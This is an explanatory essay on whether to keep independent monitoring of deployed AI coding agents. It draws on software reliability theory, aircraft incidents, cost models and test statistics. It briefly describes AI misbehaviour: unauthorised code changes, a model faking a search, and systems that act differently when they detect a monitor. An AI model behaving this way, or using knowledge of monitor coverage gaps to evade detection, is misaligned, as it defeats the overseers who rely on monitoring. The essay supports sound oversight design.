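# Keeping independent monitoring of deployed AI after developers' internal models are trusted

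## What an internal capability model is and what an independent monitor does

Developers of AI systems try to predict how their systems will behave in use, and many also run a separate monitor after release. As the predictions improve, the monitor can seem redundant. Suppose a coding agent, a language model with tools that reads a company's code, edits it and runs commands largely unsupervised, does 10 million tasks a year. After long testing, its developer predicts one unauthorised change per million tasks, meaning an alteration to code, settings or data that nobody asked for or permitted. A separate monitor reads the transcript of every task and alerts a person when it finds such a change. If the prediction is right, the monitor has about ten real cases a year to find among 10 million transcripts, which raises the question of whether the developer can remove it.

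An *internal capability model* is the developer's or the system's own account of what the system can do and how often it will fail, which people use to predict its behaviour. "Model" here means this predictive account, and "system" means the neural network. An *independent monitor* checks the system's behaviour without relying on that account, and ideally without relying on the same data, methods or management.

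A monitor's *coverage* is the share of the system's dangerous failures that it detects in time to prevent harm. If it catches eight of the year's ten unauthorised changes before they do damage, its coverage is 80%. A change flagged an hour after the customer database is lost counts as a miss. A *false alarm* is an alert or intervention when the agent was behaving acceptably. A monitor that wrongly flags one acceptable task in 10,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year in this example, or 100 for every unauthorised change. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed change would do.

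### The developer's account and the system's own

A developer's account starts from test results, but a test score doesn't measure how often a model will fail in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to estimate that rate before release. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count how many replies show each of a fixed set of misbehaviors (20 for GPT-5.4), and those frequencies are the forecast. After release, the same graders check real traffic for *backtesting*, which means comparing past predictions with what then happened, under a rule fixed in advance. For GPT-5.4, the team froze its predictions before looking at the production figures, although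 it had updated the forecasting pipeline after the model came out.

Forecasts and test results are often used in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning to support each safety claim. The book also lists monitoring as a step in a functional safety assessment, which makes figures like the coding agent's ambiguous. In the example, one unauthorised change per million tasks is the rate at which the agent makes such changes, including any that are later caught. If it were the rate at which changes get past the monitor, the prediction would no longer hold once the monitor was removed.

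The system can also have its own internal capability model. For example, a coding agent might state the probability that it will complete a database migration without touching anything else. This *self-assessment* is more specific than the developer's forecast because the system makes one for each task. But the same network does the work and estimates its chance of success, so a gap in the training data could spoil both. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a system and its monitor fail together because they share a flaw, a sensor, training data or an assumption. A system and its self-assessment can fail together in the same way.

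### What it means to judge one reliable

"Reliability" can refer to two different properties. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent gives itself a 90% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks and about 900 succeed, it is calibrated at that level. If only 700 succeed, it is overconfident. *Discrimination* is how well the predictions rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. An agent that predicts 90% for every task and succeeds on 90% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because it gives the tasks that fail the same probability as the tasks that succeed. An agent that predicts 60% before every success and 50% before every failure ranks the tasks perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

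The developer's figure of one in a million is a single rate for all tasks. Even if it is exactly right, no one can tell from it which ten tasks will go wrong.

Williams and colleagues score their own forecasts on two similar measures. "Rate calibration" measures how close the predicted frequency was to the real one, and "directional accuracy" measures whether they correctly predicted that a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the production rate. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the prediction of ten unauthorised changes a year by the coding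 agent were too low by the same factor, the actual number would be about 200.

Any judgement of reliability also holds only within limits. A forecast covers only the kinds of failure on the developer's list, so Williams and colleagues also check after release whether the list missed an important kind. It also covers only the sort of use that the tests sampled. The National Academies use the term *distribution shift* for a mismatch between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use, as when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to one with a very different mix of patients. Simulations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. Even at the coding agent's predicted rate, a million simulated tasks would contain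 no unauthorised change about 37% of the time.

### The forms that monitoring takes

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service holds up across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers transparency to people and the quality of what they receive. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring looks for wide effects on human flourishing. An unauthorised change by the coding agent could belong under functionality, security or compliance, depending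 on its cause.

The categories sort monitoring by what it measures, not by who does it or when. NIST defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in at least partial operation, which covers both a developer's own dashboard and an outside inspection. When a check acts matters a good deal in deciding whether to remove it.

The earliest check is *real-time blocking*, which holds each command until it passes, before the action takes effect. Aerospace has a well-developed method of a similar kind called runtime verification, which Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes as monitoring a system during execution to detect and respond to violations. It needs a specification precise enough to check. Goodloe notes that a monitor can tell whether an autopilot has left a defined area, but has no comparable rule for whether an image classifier has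 correctly recognised a Persian cat. Both situations arise with the coding agent. A few lines of ordinary code can check "write only inside this folder", but a monitor for "change nothing the user would object to" has to use judgement and will sometimes get it wrong.

*Offline monitoring* means reviewing a system's actions after it has carried them out. The monitor in the example works this way. So does a real one at OpenAI, which reviews the company's internal coding sessions within 30 minutes of their end, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Half an hour is soon enough to reverse a file edit but too late to recall a password the agent has posted on the internet, so what an offline monitor covers depends on which harms can be reversed.

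In a *sampled audit*, reviewers read a random share of the transcripts. Reading 1% of the coding agent's output would mean 100,000 transcripts a year.

In *periodic outside assessment*, outsiders examine a developer's AI at intervals. Until recently, they often tested the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that is about to go on sale. Apollo Research, whose business is evaluating AI models, objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that serious risks can arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that many depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Apollo wants *embedded assessors* instead, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to unreleased models, records or staff. By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to host some.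 These assessors may examine the developer's forecast more than the AI system itself. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research lab Transluce describes a six-week pilot in which it reviews OpenAI's internal evaluations to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception. This review checks the internal capability model, so it could show that one in a million is the wrong figure, but it would not stop any particular unauthorised change.

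Finally, there are *incident reports* from users and third parties, for instance from a customer who finds a branch of the code missing. These take little effort from the developer, but they arrive after the damage is done. Rao and colleagues collected complaints about the reporting system: there is no central body to report to, each incident database applies its own criteria, and workshop participants thought that what gets recorded depends heavily on press coverage.

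The same report lists difficulties common to all forms of monitoring. Participants found no trusted standards to monitor against and often could not tell what to measure. Logs contain private data, models and tools change faster than the checks on them, people who can do the work are hard to hire, and comprehensive monitoring is expensive. For functionality, teams often lack the labelled examples of correct behaviour they need to tell whether performance has declined. The report lists deceptive behaviour as a security difficulty because a system that detects a monitor may behave differently. The open questions include who should monitor, how often, and, from earlier literature, "When should we stop re-evaluating models?"

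### Independent in what respect

Someone who calls a monitor independent may mean any of four things.

*Technical* independence means that the monitor does not share the system's components, training data or measuring instruments, and so is less exposed to common-cause failure. The backtest by Williams and colleagues has limited technical independence because the same graders produced both the forecast and the production figure. If the graders could not recognise a kind of misbehaviour, it would be missing from both figures, and the two would still agree.

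*Informational* independence means that the developer doesn't choose the monitor's evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff of the nonprofit METR have access to Anthropic's internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. An outsider can avoid relying on the developer altogether by using public data, though Williams and colleagues found that this made forecasts less accurate. Forecasts built on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts built on OpenAI's recent private traffic.

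*Organisational* independence concerns who appoints the monitors, sets the thresholds and decides what becomes public. Reuters reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of its assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The problem is starker inside a single team. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes the builders of a monitor for a working AI agent deciding whether to move it from shadow mode, where its verdicts change nothing, to one where they lower quality scores and page a human. The builders wanted to ship the monitor but dreaded its noisy alerts. Before reading the trial data, they wrote down their criteria: no recurring pattern of false alarms left unfixed,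 at least one confirmed catch or else a clean record, and a cost they could sustain.

*Financial* independence means that the monitor's income does not depend on pleasing the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic directly funds the consultancy Accenture's evaluation work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against other significant commercial ties of this sort.

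In practice, a monitor can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a team employed by the developer can run a monitor that shares no data or code with the agent, while a nonprofit that takes no money from the developer may see only the logs the developer hands over.

### Four decisions that "removal" can hide

A proposal to remove the coding agent's monitor could mean switching it off. Nobody would then read the transcripts, and people would learn of the year's unauthorised changes only when a user noticed one or something broke.

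It could also mean sampling less. A monitor that reads 1% of transcripts will find one of the ten changes predicted each year about once in ten years, so nearly all protection against individual changes is lost. The sample still tests the forecast. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a hundred times the prediction, the first year's sample would contain about ten cases.

A monitor's replacement might be a better monitor, a rule that blocks actions instead of reviewing them afterward, or the old monitor returned to shadow mode. It might also be the agent's self-assessment, with a human reviewing only the tasks to which the agent assigns a low probability of success. In that case, the internal capability model has replaced the monitor, and no independent monitor is left.

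Finally, an outside body that runs the monitor could hand it to the developer. The software need not change, and its coverage would stay the same at first. But the developer would then set the alert threshold, decide who sees the alerts, and be able to make any of the other three decisions without asking anyone.

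## Reliability theory: what a second check adds and when it stops paying

Nuclear reactors often have a protection system with two *channels*, components that can each shut the reactor down alone. Suppose each channel fails on one in 1,000 *demands*, the occasions when the reactor needs shutting down. If the channels fail independently, we can multiply the two rates, and both will fail together on one in a million demands. But channels usually don't fail independently, because some demands are hard for both. Multiplying the failure rates of an AI agent and its monitor is likewise correct only if they fail independently.

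Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this in mathematical form. They imagine a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x. If someone picks two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that turn up in use gives

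P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (average of θ)² and leaves out the variance of θ, which is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So if some inputs are harder than others, two teams that never communicate will still tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs.

The effect can be large. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and no chance of failing on the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail on 1% of the hard demands, or one demand in 10,000. Multiplying the two programs' overall failure rates would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. Adding the second program therefore cuts failures by a factor of 10, not 1,000.

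Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the chance that both programs fail is

pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the two failure rates. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the pair does better than independence. Littlewood and Miller show that this is possible in theory. If difficulty doesn't vary at all for one of the programs, the covariance is zero whatever happens in the other. For example, a monitor that caught the same share of failures on every kind of task would miss failures independently of where the agent made them.

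In practice, hardly anyone knows the difficulty functions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the original model as essentially conceptual for this reason. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, derived a usable number from it for a reactor protection system with software in only one of its two channels. They could sort the demands into fewer than 20 types and estimate how often the hardware failed on each, but for the software they had only a single overall failure rate. They therefore assumed the worst case, in which the software fails on the type of demand that the other channel handles least well, and fails on other types only if it has more failures than that type can account for.

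The developer of the coding agent could do the same. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of planted unauthorised changes in ordinary file edits but only 40% in database migrations. If the developer doesn't know where the agent's real failures occur, the cautious assumption is that they are all in migrations, which puts coverage at 40%. Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the exact rate of undetected failures when the miss rate is measured on the agent's own failures. But a developer with ten real failures a year has too few to measure it, and planted failures may be easier to spot, by an amount that only experiments can show.

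### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found one kind of design in which multiplication is legitimate. Their motivating case is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which one of them had helped assess in the early 1990s. Its primary channel is software of about 100,000 lines, much of it for testing its own hardware and managing spare components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the channel was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired, does far less and doesn't depend on software. Either channel can shut the reactor down.

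The secondary channel is so simple that engineers might claim it has no design faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept this as certain but might accept it as probably true. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess the complex channel, A, by how often it fails and the simple channel, B, by the probability that it can fail at all.

They call B "perfect" if it will never commit the critical failure in question, however long it runs. It could have other flaws. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. (They set aside random hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better.) The derivation has five steps:

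1. On any demand, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect. That makes four combinations.
2. The system fails only if both channels fail. This rules out both combinations in which A works, and also the one in which A fails but B is perfect. The only combination left is that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. An imperfect B would still handle some of the demands on which A fails. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for that and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. So P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
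4. By the rules of probability, P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
5. Learning that B has a fault somewhere tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. So P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) is just pA, and

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The last step would be wrong for two ordinary channels. If B fails on a demand, the demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail on it too. But imperfection is a fixed property of B and doesn't depend on how hard the demand is. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. One urn holds every demand the system could meet, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other holds every program that B's development process could have produced, with a black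 ball for each unsatisfactory one. The colour of a ball drawn from the first urn gives no information about the colour of a ball drawn from the second.

This reasoning treats pA and pB as known, and in reality assessors have to estimate them. Their doubts about the two numbers can be linked: if A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make B less trustworthy. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubt into one further number, C, the assessors' probability that both channels have a fault in common. They assume that such a fault always makes the system fail. The bound becomes

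C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are now the assessors' estimates, assuming no shared fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider C = 1 in 100,000, PA = 1 in 1,000 and PB = 1 in 100 plausible for a well-designed system. The result is about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from C. Improving either channel cannot bring the total below C. British assessors commonly set a "claim limit" of this kind, refusing to credit any system with a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good its evidence.

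Evidence that B is perfect has to come mostly from analysing B. Zhao and colleagues report from their earlier work that, in the worst case, even an endless run of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny failure rate would have passed them all too. They relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure rate below a very small ε. The bound is then ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. If a reactor makes two demands a year for 50 years, ε would need to be about one in 10,000 for a 99% chance that B never fails.

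### Why the bound leaves out an AI monitor

The coding agent's monitor is a language model, and with 80% coverage it is known to miss things. The probability that it is imperfect is therefore 1, and the bound reduces to pA × 1, the agent's own failure rate, as if there were no monitor. The monitor may still be very useful, but its value has to be estimated from measured coverage, which brings back the problem of tasks that are hard for both the agent and the monitor. If the two are similar models with similar training data, the covariance is probably positive.

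Better engineering is unlikely to close this gap for a monitor that has to use judgement. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be *verifiable*, *honest* and *sound* all at once, though it should be. Verifiable means small and simple enough for a formal proof that it works, honest means that it intervenes only when there is a real danger, and sound means that it keeps the car safe across a wide range of normal conditions. A monitor that reliably recognises danger without braking for nothing needs sophisticated perception, which in practice means a large neural network. No one can write down exactly what such a network should output for every image, and proof methods can't handle networks of that size. Even ordinary software takes a lot of work to verify. Chow and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about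 10,000 lines whose proof took 25 to 30 person-years.

For the coding agent, the bound would apply to a monitor that enforces "write only inside this folder", which could plausibly be perfect, but not to one that enforces "change nothing the user would object to", which can't be perfect.

Chow and colleagues propose a way around the problem for some cases. The main system has to supply evidence that its next action is safe, and a simple monitor only checks that evidence. In one test, which used a one-tenth-scale racecar and confetti as snow, the main system filtered out laser reflections from the confetti and passed the remaining points to the monitor. The monitor then checked that the points were far enough away and covered the lane densely enough. The car's sensors sign their readings, so the main system can't invent them. Similarly, a coding agent might have to submit a signed record of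 a fresh backup before deleting a database table. This approach would work for harms where evidence of safety can be checked, but no such record can show that the user would not mind an action unless the system asks the user.

### The cost of false alarms

A reactor can shut down when in doubt, but an aircraft in flight has to keep going. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a design in which one channel does all the work and a monitor raises an alarm if it violates a safety requirement. This is closer to the coding agent's situation. Their upper bound on the risk per unit of time is

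c1(M1 + FA·PB1) + c2(M2 + FB2·PB2)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c1 | Cost of a failure that the monitor misses |
| M1 | Rate of missed failures that come from something the system and monitor share, such as a sensor |
| FA | Rate at which the system fails for all other reasons |
| PB1 | Probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, so that there is at least one it would miss |
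| c2 | Cost of a false alarm |
| M2 | Rate of false alarms that come from something the system and monitor share |
| FB2 | Rate of all other false alarms, if the monitor is capable of them |
| PB2 | Probability that the monitor is capable of them |

The monitor reduces the risk in the first half of the formula. If M1 is small, a PB1 of one in 1,000 removes nearly all the risk from failures. The second half is risk that the monitor adds. Littlewood and Rushby think PB2 has to be very low, perhaps one in a million, unless a false alarm does little harm or testing has shown that FB2 is small. They illustrate the formula with two aircraft incidents.

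On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one of its four engines, and a few minutes later a second engine began to fail. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but not in the tanks that fed those engines. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007) describes what went wrong. Two computers managed the fuel, with one in charge. About three hours into the flight, the one in charge lost its ability to move fuel between tanks. Its links to the warning system had also failed, so the crew received no warning. The crew opened the fuel page six times afterwards without noticing anything wrong. The total was correct, and nothing required them to check how the fuel was distributed.

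The aircraft also had a separate back-up device that measured the fuel level in each tank and could send its own low-fuel signal. But the computer that issues warnings ignored this signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and at least one still appeared to be working. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam on three engines. The investigators recommended that the back-up signal should trigger a warning whatever the condition of the other systems.

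Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers were trying to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could estimate the level more accurately. If so, the designers kept the monitor but let it issue warnings only when the main system appeared faulty. A developer would make the same choice by using an agent's self-assessment to select which tasks a human reviews. This choice makes M1 large in the formula. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem hours earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

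The other incident shows the harm a false alarm can do. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, lost speed near West Palm Beach, rolled steeply left and right and dropped more than 3,000 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains that the computers behind the cockpit displays check their data for signs of error, and reset and test themselves if the aircraft seems to be rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Flight 903 really was rolling that fast. The captain reported that the main displays disappeared for "2 to 3 seconds", and the first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest."

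This monitor worked exactly as its designers had specified, but they had chosen to monitor a poor sign of the fault they were looking for. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a perfect monitor of an imperfect indicator is of little use. How well an indicator matches the real danger also varies between situations, so even a very simple monitor can run into the problem of hard demands. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design here and suggest alternatives such as error-detecting codes on the data. The Safety Board asked for a software change so that the displays would not reset during this kind of upset.

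This false alarm came at a bad time partly because extreme manoeuvres look like faulty data, so the monitor was most likely to intervene when the pilots most needed their displays. A monitor that blocks a coding agent's commands could do similar harm. An agent that is repairing a crashed server at night will issue commands that look abnormal, and blocking them would prolong the outage. The average harm per false alarm would not show this link between timing and harm. The offline monitor in the example only alerts a person, so its false alarms mostly waste that person's time.

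### A rule for keeping or dropping the monitor

Littlewood and Rushby don't include the cost of running the monitor, but adding it turns their formula into a decision rule. Without a monitor, the risk is c1(M1 + FA), on the assumption that the shared faults would still cause failures. With a monitor, it is the amount in their formula plus a running cost, R. The c1·M1 term appears in both and cancels out, so the monitor is worth keeping if

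c1·FA·(1 − PB1) > c2(M2 + FB2·PB2) + R

For an AI monitor, PB1 is 1 and the left side would be zero. Measured coverage has to take the place of 1 − PB1, applied to all the system's failures, and the number of false alarms observed replaces the bracket on the right:

cost per failure × failures per year × coverage > cost per false alarm × false alarms per year + running cost

The main economic argument for removing monitors is that, if the agent keeps improving, they will eventually cost more than they save. When a developer halves the agent's failure rate, the monitor's benefit also halves. Its cost stays almost the same, because it still has to read every transcript, and false alarms come from the millions of tasks in which the agent behaved acceptably.

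Suppose that each unauthorised change by the coding agent costs $20,000 and that the monitor stops 80% of them. The monitor costs $300,000 a year to run and raises one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, or 10,000 a year, each costing $50 in staff time. False alarms therefore cost $500,000 a year, bringing the total to $800,000. At the predicted rate of one failure per million tasks, the agent makes ten unauthorised changes a year. The monitor stops eight of them, which saves only $160,000, so the developer should drop it. Even with a tenth as many false alarms, the monitor would cost $350,000 a year, more than twice what it saves.

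Apart from the money, false alarms are a problem. Only eight of about 10,000 alerts a year would be real, so a reviewer would dismiss over 1,200 false alarms for every real case. The reviewer could easily start dismissing alerts without reading them, and coverage would then fall below 80%.

All of this assumes the predicted failure rate is right. The monitor breaks even at 50 failures a year, or one in 200,000 tasks. Suppose the developer is 90% sure of its prediction but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 10,000.

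| Failure rate | Failures per year | Saving from the monitor | Cost of the monitor | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per million tasks | 10 | $160,000 | $800,000 | −$640,000 |
| One per 10,000 tasks | 1,000 | $16,000,000 | $800,000 | +$15,200,000 |
| 90% chance of the lower rate, 10% of the higher | 109 (expected) | $1,744,000 | $800,000 | +$944,000 |

The expected saving is now about $1.74 million, so the developer should keep the monitor. Nearly all of that saving comes from the case where the prediction is wrong. A 4% chance of the higher rate would be enough to justify the cost.

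Two other assumptions matter here. The first is that the monitor still catches 80% of failures if the prediction is wrong. A failure rate a hundred times higher than predicted might well come from a kind of failure the developer never thought of, and the monitor might be bad at recognising it too. The monitor would still pay for itself if it caught at least about a third of those failures. Below that, it would cost more than it saved, even with a 10% chance of the higher rate.

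The other assumption is that the doubt lasts all year. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the monitor would catch about two unauthorised changes a day, whereas at the predicted rate it would catch one every six or seven weeks. Within a few weeks the developer would know which rate was closer and could reconsider full monitoring. After that, checking a 1% sample would provide much of the same benefit for less money, until a new version of the agent or a new kind of customer made the old figures unreliable. The example therefore justifies full monitoring for a period after release and after each major change. Whether it justifies permanent monitoring depends on how often the agent and its use change.

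### If the safety case is sound

In a footnote, Littlewood and Rushby go further than the argument from cost and concede that the monitor is redundant if the safety case is sound, because the case should already show that the system meets its safety requirements. The monitor protects against the possibility that the case is flawed.

A developer therefore can't justify removing the monitor with the safety case alone. The prediction of one failure per million tasks assumes that the internal capability model is right. The developer also needs a probability that the model is wrong, which can't be derived from the model itself. A better source is the record of earlier predictions by the same method. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts were usually off by a factor of two to five. An error of that size would give the coding agent 20 to 50 failures a year, which is no more than the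 break-even point. With an error like their worst one for GPT-5.4, a factor of about 20, the monitor would save $3.2 million. The decision depends on how often such large errors happen, and a handful of forecasts is too few to establish that.

Regulators who lack such a record sometimes set a fixed limit on how low a failure rate they will believe. If an assessor refused to credit the coding agent with a failure rate below one in 100,000 tasks, we would have to assume 100 failures a year when applying the rule. The monitor would then save $1.6 million, so it would stay. (The British limit is for demands on protection systems, so applying it to software tasks is only an illustration.) Aviation authorities have expressed a similar doubt. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2006 position paper by certification experts from the Americas and Europe, who were concerned that careful development alone might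 not give enough confidence in complex flight-critical software and recommended adding fault tolerance, for example through a second, different implementation.

The footnote also assumes that the safety case doesn't depend on the monitor. Aircraft guidelines allow a system to reach the highest assurance level with a main channel developed to a lower level, if the monitor meets the highest one. A developer who removed that monitor would have to redo the safety case for the main channel, and the calculation should include that cost.

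The rule limits how many monitors are worth adding. Someone in favour of removal could object that the footnote's reasoning would justify endless monitors: any safety case might be flawed, including the one for the monitor, so a second monitor would seem to be needed to catch what the first misses, and then a third. But with the 10% doubt, the first monitor leaves only about 22 of the expected 109 failures undetected. A second monitor with the same coverage and costs would catch about 17 of them and save around $350,000, well below the $800,000 it costs. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the changes that get past the first monitor are likely to be the hard ones. To be worth having, a second monitor would need to be much cheaper than the first, or good at catching the failures the first tends to miss.

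## Statistics: how much good performance would justify fewer checks

In the cost example, the coding agent's monitor costs more than it saves if the agent makes fewer than 50 unauthorised changes a year, or one per 200,000 tasks. The developer predicts ten a year. It could test this prediction by reviewing every task for a while and checking for unauthorised changes. The lower the failure rate it wants to prove, the longer this would take.

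### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on a proportion p of its tasks, and the outcome of one task doesn't affect the next. The chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a run p could still be above zero, but a large p would make the run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give the run less than a 5% chance. The largest p they can't rule out solves

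(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). The 99% bound is about 4.6/n.

To show that the agent fails less than once in 200,000 tasks, the developer needs 600,000 tasks in a row without a failure. The agent does about 27,000 tasks a day, so this takes 22 days. But the monitor recognises only 80% of failures, so the developer actually needs 600,000 / 0.8 = 750,000 tasks without a recognised failure, which takes 27 days. If the predicted failure rate of one in a million is right, the agent has about a 55% chance of achieving this.

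With a busy agent, the developer can therefore settle the cost question in about a month. A clean run is a poor way to confirm the predicted failure rate, though. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million tasks without a failure, and an agent that fails exactly once in a million tasks has only a 5% chance of getting that far without failing. Counting failures would work better. If reviewers recognise eight in the first year, as predicted, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 18 a year, well below break-even.

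If each unauthorised change cost $20 million instead of $20,000, the monitor would break even at one failure every 20 years, or one in 200 million tasks. Showing that the failure rate is that low would take 600 million clean tasks, which the agent would need 60 years to complete, even if the monitor recognised every failure.

### Failure rates too low to test

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) addresses this problem for self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that they are no more dangerous than that, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The real requirement is higher, because real cars will sometimes kill people. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers,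 the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are some 70 times more common than deaths, so showing that the cars match the human injury rate would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving. Kalra and Paddock point out that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A single failure is also weak evidence. Distinguishing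 this system from one that is ten times worse, with small chances of error either way, would require three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure on each input stays constant.

Butler and Finelli also look at ways to speed this up. One is a "reliability growth model", which extrapolates the improvement as developers fix the faults they find. When Butler and Finelli fitted one to test data from six programs and extended the trend to the required level, the last fault that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Another is testing faster than real time, which helps with a system that receives one input a month but not with a flight controller that receives ten a second.

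An AI developer is better placed than an aircraft maker to accumulate test runs, because it can run thousands of copies of an agent on simulated tasks at once. But simulated tasks count as evidence only as far as they resemble real ones, and somebody has to judge every result. Butler and Finelli note that judging a result often takes much longer than the run itself.

They see little reason to think that a reliability model accurate at moderate failure rates is also accurate at very low ones, and no experiment could show that it is. This conclusion applies directly to internal capability models. The forecasts OpenAI checked after release concerned misbehaviour common enough to count. A developer could build an excellent record with such forecasts and still have no evidence about a failure that happens once in 100 million tasks.

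Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. They start with one who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another s hours at

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some period without a failure has a one-half chance of running equally long again without one. A year without failure gives even odds of another such year, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must have almost that much confidence before testing begins.

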